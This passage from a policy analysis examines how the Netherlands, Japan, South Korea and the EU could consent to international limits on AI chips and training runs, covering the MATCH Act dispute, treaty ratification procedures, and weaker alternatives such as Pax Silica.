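The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill in June, and its criticism sharpened in the autumn. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise". That account comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in publicising the quarrel, but Dutch sources describe the same campaign. The Dutch parliament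 wrote to Congress in early December, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), and Jetten then announced his own appeal.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. Germany has its own reasons, since its companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with the United States on an equal footing. Several ministers also raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, who joined by video.

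Šefčovič's offer matters for an AI agreement. The Dutch already restrict many of ASML's exports, so their complaint is largely about who decides, though the money at stake in China must also affect how strongly they object. An American limit on computing inside the Netherlands would raise the same complaint more directly, though it might cost Dutch industry less.

If the bill passes, the EU could add it to the blocking statute. ASML would then break European law by obeying the Act and risk losing its American components by ignoring it. The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, which lets it impose tariffs and restrict services, investment and public contracts when another country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state. A deadline to change Dutch export policy seems to fit that description reasonably well. But a qualified majority of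 member states would have to agree that coercion had occurred, and some might not want a trade war over ASML's sales to China.

China might also retaliate. Reiners expects Beijing would readily make an example of the Netherlands if ASML cut off its Chinese customers, and notes that China's 2025 rare earth restrictions also hit European companies.

The bill's chances in Congress have improved. Reiners attributes this to the Megaspeed scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips, which weakened Jensen Huang, the most influential opponent of tighter controls. Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

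On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the plan the last approval it needed, after House and Senate leaders had already accepted it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The three bills were not yet law on 7 December, when *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was making an urgent trip to lobby against the MATCH Act. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to apply the act even if it passes.

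### If a host state refused openly

Suppose the United States used licence conditions to impose a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on South Korean companies, and the National Assembly responded with a law forbidding them to comply. American auditors would lose access almost immediately, and companies would have to stop sending reports.

Location checks would last a little longer. Korean officials could order operators to block the requests. American officials would notice that the chips had stopped responding, but could not tell whether they were still in Sejong or on their way to China. A chip that needed regular permission from its supplier would stop working if the supplier withheld it, whatever the Assembly decided. This is the only tool that could directly stop a computation after a refusal, but the government would have foreseen that and might never have allowed companies to install such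 chips.

The United States could still stop supplies on its own, which would hurt South Korea badly within a few years as its chips became outdated. But if Nvidia had already delivered the 260,000 GPUs it has planned for the country, the cut-off would come far too late to prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The GPUs could reach that total in about two days if someone could run them together.

Penalties would put the most pressure on companies. Samsung's directors would not want to lose the company's Texas fabs, but they would be living in South Korea, where prosecutors could charge them for obeying Washington. In 1982, European companies obeyed their own governments' orders to ship equipment despite American penalties, and Korean companies might well do the same.

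The United States would also have to consider how the penalties would affect its own industry. It could blacklist a small Korean cloud company without much trouble, but a serious attempt to cripple SK Hynix or Samsung would leave Nvidia short of HBM for the chips it sells to American customers.

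## What ratification adds to a domestic law or a political promise

A host state can regulate its own fabs and data centres without a treaty. South Korea's National Assembly could pass an ordinary statute that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires everyone with more than 16 H100s to register them, and caps Samsung's output of AI chips. The statute could also let Chinese inspectors in to check compliance. An operator in Sejong would face the same rules and fines with or without an international agreement.

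Ratification matters more to governments outside South Korea, because a parliament that passes a law can also repeal it. Japan restricted arms exports through domestic policy alone. The government adopted the restrictions in 1967, tightened them in 1976 and kept to them, with some exceptions, until April 2014, when the cabinet replaced them with looser ones without a vote in the Diet. The original restrictions lasted 47 years, longer than many treaties, but no other country had a legal right to object to the change. Even a country that had given something up in return for the restrictions would have had no claim against Japan.

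### What other governments could rely on

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty it has ratified. If the Dutch parliament repealed a training cap that the Netherlands had accepted by treaty, Dutch companies might be free to train larger models, but the Netherlands would be in breach. The other parties could demand that it restore the cap. If the breach was serious enough, they could also suspend some of their own obligations.

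Treaties also set terms for leaving. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the INF Treaty on missiles required six months. The United States gave notice under the INF Treaty in February 2019 and left that August. A country can therefore leave a treaty it has ratified, but the other parties get a warning, which they might not get if it repealed a domestic law. For AI, the warning would be of little use if inspectors had to leave on the first day, because South Korea's planned GPUs could finish a very large training run within days. Monitoring would have to continue until the notice period ended.

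A host state that invites foreign inspectors under its own law can also send them home. When North Korea refused the special inspection in 1993, the IAEA's board could find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, because North Korea had brought a safeguards agreement into force the year before. Had the inspectors been there only by invitation, the refusal would have looked suspicious but broken no agreement.

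A statute can restrict a government's own projects, but lawmakers often exempt the armed forces, as the EU did in its AI Act. Under a treaty with no military exception, that exemption would itself be a violation. Other governments would still have to discover any secret military project.

Ratification may also give the parties somewhere to take a dispute, if the treaty provides for it. The Netherlands and Japan accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, with reservations, but South Korea, the United States and China do not. An AI agreement would therefore need its own clause on arbitration or a court. Judges would be too slow to stop a three-week training run, but they could decide less urgent questions, such as whether a fab's tracking system is good enough or who pays when an inspector leaks a design.

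A state can bind itself without ratifying anything. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere had created a legal obligation. A Korean president could in principle make a similar promise about training runs. But when France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand went back to the court and lost, because the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests. A promise precise enough to cover FLOP counts, pooled chips and inspectors' access would be about as long as a treaty, and a president who made it alone would probably face a constitutional dispute at home.

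### Why ratification may leave companies unbound

Ratification binds the state, but it may not bind SK Hynix or ASML until the host state passes a law implementing the treaty, even where treaties have considerable force in domestic courts.

Article 6 of South Korea's Constitution gives a properly concluded treaty the same effect as domestic law, and in 2005 the Supreme Court used a world trade agreement to strike down a provincial ordinance that subsidised local food for school lunches. The Dutch Constitution goes further, because Article 94 requires courts to set aside statutes that conflict with treaty provisions that bind everyone. Under Article 93, provisions bind everyone once published, if their content allows it. Japan's Constitution requires the country to observe its treaties faithfully.

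Arms control treaties assign duties to governments. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, prohibits each party from permitting training runs above its limits, so a company could argue that no one had ordered it to do anything. The draft also does not specify which ministry Naver must notify or how large a fine a Dutch judge should impose. Japan avoided this gap with chemical weapons by passing its implementing law before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

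The United States has the same problem in a more severe form. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. Texas refused to reconsider the death sentence of one of them, José Medellín. In 2008 the US Supreme Court agreed that the country had an international duty to comply, but held that American courts could not enforce it without an Act of Congress. Texas executed Medellín that August. A Dutch or Korean government would therefore want the United States to pass an implementing law as well as ratify the treaty, particularly as most of the world's AI computing power is there.

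### Three weaker kinds of consent

Governments that could not agree on a treaty might accept something looser. They could pass similar laws separately, sign a political declaration, or each make an executive agreement (one that needs no US Senate vote) with the United States.

| | Parallel domestic laws | Non-binding declaration | Executive agreement with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Each state can cap its own fabs, but has no agreed share of a world total | Can announce quotas, which domestic law must enforce | Can set a quota that the host owes to Washington |
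| Declaration | National registers, shared if the government chooses | Can promise to exchange figures | Can give American officials the register |
| Training | National caps, probably at different thresholds | Can set a common threshold | Can set a cap, which Washington could waive |
| Inspection | By local officials, with foreigners as guests | By invitation | By American officials. Chinese ones need separate consent |
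| How it ends | One parliament changes its law | A government stops complying | Either side gives notice under the agreement's terms |

An advantage of parallel laws is that no country has to wait for another. In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway separately banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. World CFC production fell for several years, then began to rise again as other uses grew, and in 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. Training runs can move more easily than aerosol factories. If Japan adopted a cap and South Korea did not, SoftBank could rent chips in Sejong, and members of Japan's parliament would know this before they voted on the cap.

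Separate laws would also leave states unable to check whether a rival had complied. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips because they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. The Netherlands and Japan might trust each other's registers, but China has no obvious reason to trust either.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative that Japan and South Korea joined at its launch, is the broadest declaration among the allied chip states. It began with seven signatories, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August 2026. The Dutch trade minister signed in Washington in June, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU the same week, according to its *Commission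 signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Taiwan has taken part in meetings but has not signed.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page of shared intentions. The governments recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each of them with its own law. They also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, which is close to the opposite of a cap on computing power. The text has no production quotas, chip registers, training thresholds, inspectors or withdrawal procedure. It also does not mention China by name, as The Korea Times (2025) noted when South Korea signed.

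A second document is even further from a training limit. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

The initiative became a little more concrete on 15 November 2026, when ten governments, including Japan and South Korea but not the Netherlands, signed the San Francisco Declaration. It defines sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reported that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign that week, and noted that the declaration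 creates neither a common control list nor binding export limits. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration leaves implementation open.

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative after listing critics' objections that it is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. Criticising Pax Silica for lacking binding limits is somewhat unfair, since its members wanted secure supplies and never set out to restrain AI. Membership does not show that a government has agreed to give up control of its territory. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency developing a Pax Silica industrial zone said that Washington had asked for the site to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. The American official in charge, Jacob Helberg, denied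 seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors.

#### How much a political promise can carry

A non-binding text could contain far stricter terms than these. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran consisted of political commitments, and the State Department told Congress it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. It still limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges at its main enrichment plant and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and it provided for frequent inspections. An AI declaration could set chip quotas and training limits just as precisely.

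The Iranian case is of limited use as a model for two reasons. First, the inspectors' basic right of entry came from a safeguards agreement that Iran had brought into force in 1974, and their wider access came from an additional protocol that Iran applied provisionally. Second, the promises broke down quickly. The United States left the deal in May 2018, Iran first exceeded the deal's limits in July 2019, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

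Political standards can also lead to domestic law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body on money laundering, issues non-binding recommendations. In June 2014 it publicly criticised Japan for failing to pass the laws it had promised, and by the end of November the Diet had passed three. Japanese banks' strong interest in their country's reputation probably mattered more than the recommendations' legal status. A non-binding standard for chip registers might work similarly if banks, insurers or cloud customers avoided countries without a register.

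This has some political basis. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which the Dutch government published on 10 November 2026, the participants accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. The declaration is labelled a "diplomatic statement".

#### Agreements with Washington

An executive agreement can bind both countries under international law and give American inspectors a clear right of entry. But the term "executive agreement" describes only the American procedure. The agreement on the status of US forces in South Korea needed no Senate vote, yet the Korean National Assembly approved it in October 1966. Under the Dutch and Japanese constitutions, the need for parliamentary approval also depends on what an agreement does, so the US president signing a training cap without the Senate would not by itself exempt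 it from approval by their parliaments.

The more serious weakness is that the host would owe its duties only to the United States, so China could not complain if the United States waived them. The INF Treaty offers a precedent for a partial remedy. Besides their agreement with the United States, the five European host states exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union about inspections. The Netherlands or Japan could do the same with China, though notes covering quotas, registers and training would begin to resemble the treaty they were meant to avoid.

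The US president can usually end such an agreement without asking Congress. That would trouble a host government that had turned away customers or left a new fab unbuilt because of the agreement, though it might not trouble one that wanted a way out.

### Who has to approve a treaty

In the Netherlands, Article 91 of the Constitution requires both houses of parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the country. Approval is tacit if neither house, nor a fifth of the members of either, asks for a vote within 30 days of the treaty's submission. A treaty allowing Chinese inspectors at ASML would certainly prompt a request for a vote. A simple majority is enough unless the treaty conflicts with the Constitution, which requires a two-thirds majority in each house. Article 91 also requires parliament's approval to withdraw, so a minister could not drop the treaty as easily as Karremans suspended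 the Nexperia order.

Japan's cabinet concludes treaties under Article 73 of the Constitution, with the Diet's approval. Under Articles 60 and 61, the lower house prevails if the two houses cannot agree, or if the upper house takes no final action within 30 days. In 1974 the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, set out which kinds of international agreement need the Diet's approval, including those that require new legislation or spending. A treaty duty to register every cluster above 16 H100s would require new legislation, so the Diet would have to approve the treaty.

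South Korea's president ratifies treaties under Article 73 of its Constitution. Article 60 requires the National Assembly's consent to several kinds of treaty, including those that restrict sovereignty, impose a heavy financial burden or concern matters of legislation. The Assembly can consent by a simple majority if at least half its members attend. An AI agreement with a production cap and foreign inspectors would fall into at least two of these categories.

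Governments sometimes choose a weaker form of commitment to avoid a ratification vote. In November 2025 South Korea and the United States signed a memorandum on $350 billion of Korean investment. The Korean government called it non-binding and did not seek the National Assembly's consent under Article 60 of the constitution, although the opposition argued that so large a sum required it. The Assembly still had to vote on a domestic law to carry out the plan, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened higher tariffs because the law had not passed.

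By ratifying the draft treaty, all three parliaments would also accept any amendments the United States and China later agreed on. Article 92 of the Dutch Constitution allows a treaty to give powers to an international institution, so Dutch law can accommodate this.

Taiwan, which could not join in the ordinary way, would need a substitute like its nuclear safeguards arrangement.

### Why the EU might have to join as well

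The Netherlands may not be able to accept every part of an AI treaty alone. The EU has exclusive power over foreign trade policy, including exports of dual-use goods. Member states can act there only where EU law allows it, as the Dual-Use Regulation does for the Dutch list of chipmaking machines. The EU also has exclusive power to conclude agreements that could affect its common rules or change their scope. A treaty ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably fall under this power, because the AI Act already regulates models, with its strictest duties starting at 10²⁵ FLOP.

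The Dutch have come up against these limits before. In June 2002 the Netherlands agreed to let American customs officers work in the port of Rotterdam and help select containers for inspection. Several other member states made similar arrangements. The European Commission began legal proceedings against them, arguing that customs was a matter for the Community, and dropped the cases after the Community and the United States signed their own agreement in April 2004. Allowing American chip inspectors to work in Rotterdam could lead to the same dispute.

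But the EU could not fully replace the Netherlands, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and the AI Act does not cover military models. The most likely result is a "mixed" agreement, which both the EU and its members join. Nuclear safeguards already work this way: Euratom, the European nuclear community, is a party to the Netherlands' agreement with the IAEA.

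A host state in the EU can also be bound by a treaty it has not ratified itself. Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an agreement that the EU concludes binds its member states. On trade matters, the member states' governments can often approve such an agreement by a qualified majority, usually with the European Parliament's consent. The Netherlands could therefore be outvoted on a treaty limiting exports of chipmaking machines and still have to apply it. The Commission signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI for the EU in September 2024, and the Netherlands did not sign separately.

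The parts of an AI agreement that need national ratification, probably including inspectors' access to defence sites, would take longer to apply. The EU and Canada signed a mixed trade agreement in October 2016, and the Dutch Senate approved it only in July 2022. Most of it had applied provisionally since 2017, but the parts that needed national ratification had to wait.

### Whose consent comes first

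Proposals for AI agreements differ on which governments should move first, and therefore on how much the allied chip states could shape the terms.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up. They therefore want nearly every country to join the pause, through persuasion, benefits or sanctions. If a country still refused, they believe a determined coalition could suppress its AI development enough to remove the threat.

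This approach is difficult because the states with the chip factories would have to accept rules written by the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI. The dispute over the MATCH Act suggests that the Dutch government might not welcome a deadline from the United States, and it might be no happier with one set jointly by the United States and China.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence for their view. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and almost every country eventually joined. But the non-nuclear governments first won changes, including regular reviews and an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty. The Netherlands signed in 1968 and ratified in 1975, after Euratom had settled its inspection arrangements with the IAEA. Japan, which wanted terms as favourable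 as Euratom's, ratified in 1976. On this record, the two powers could probably draw in the allied chip states, but they would have to bargain for it, and the bargaining might take far too long for a treaty with a 120-day deadline for registering chips.

*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 essay by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its partners regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely and coordinate export controls so that countries outside the group cannot undercut them. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The plan depends heavily on the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because their factories give the group its leverage. They would also regulate their own companies under their own law, which avoids most of the legal problems with American rules.

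A club of allies does not restrain China, however. If Chinese developers kept training larger models on domestic or smuggled chips, the members would come under pressure to relax their own limits. One counterargument is that controls on chips and machines could keep outsiders too far behind for this to matter. Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote in 2024 that strong export controls and very secure model weights might let the United States control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. They also noted that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. Both points depend on a lead that others cannot close, and the second weakens as South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states install more chips. O'Keefe's plan is easier to start than the draft treaty, but it would not by itself give China a reason to stop training larger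 models.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues focus on the quality of each country's regulation. They propose an international organisation that would set standards and certify whole jurisdictions, leaving governments to license and inspect companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting chips and other AI inputs to them, so a state could stay out, but its industry would lose sales and supplies.

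Aviation shows that pressure to meet treaty standards can work on an allied chip state. In August 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that South Korea's oversight of its airlines fell short of international standards. Korean carriers could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. South Korea changed its law, hired more inspectors, and regained its safety rating in December. The standards came from a convention that South Korea had joined in 1952, so it had already agreed to the system that set them.

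The threat of losing certification is less believable for the countries that matter most. If the organisation found fault with Taiwan's regulation, the other members would have to stop buying Taiwanese chips or justify an exception for the supplier they depend on most. Lesser penalties, such as delaying new machines while old contracts continued, would make the threat more believable. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, because governments would be much less willing to open military systems to outsiders. This makes the scheme easier to join, but it would allow a defence ministry in a certified country to train any system it liked.
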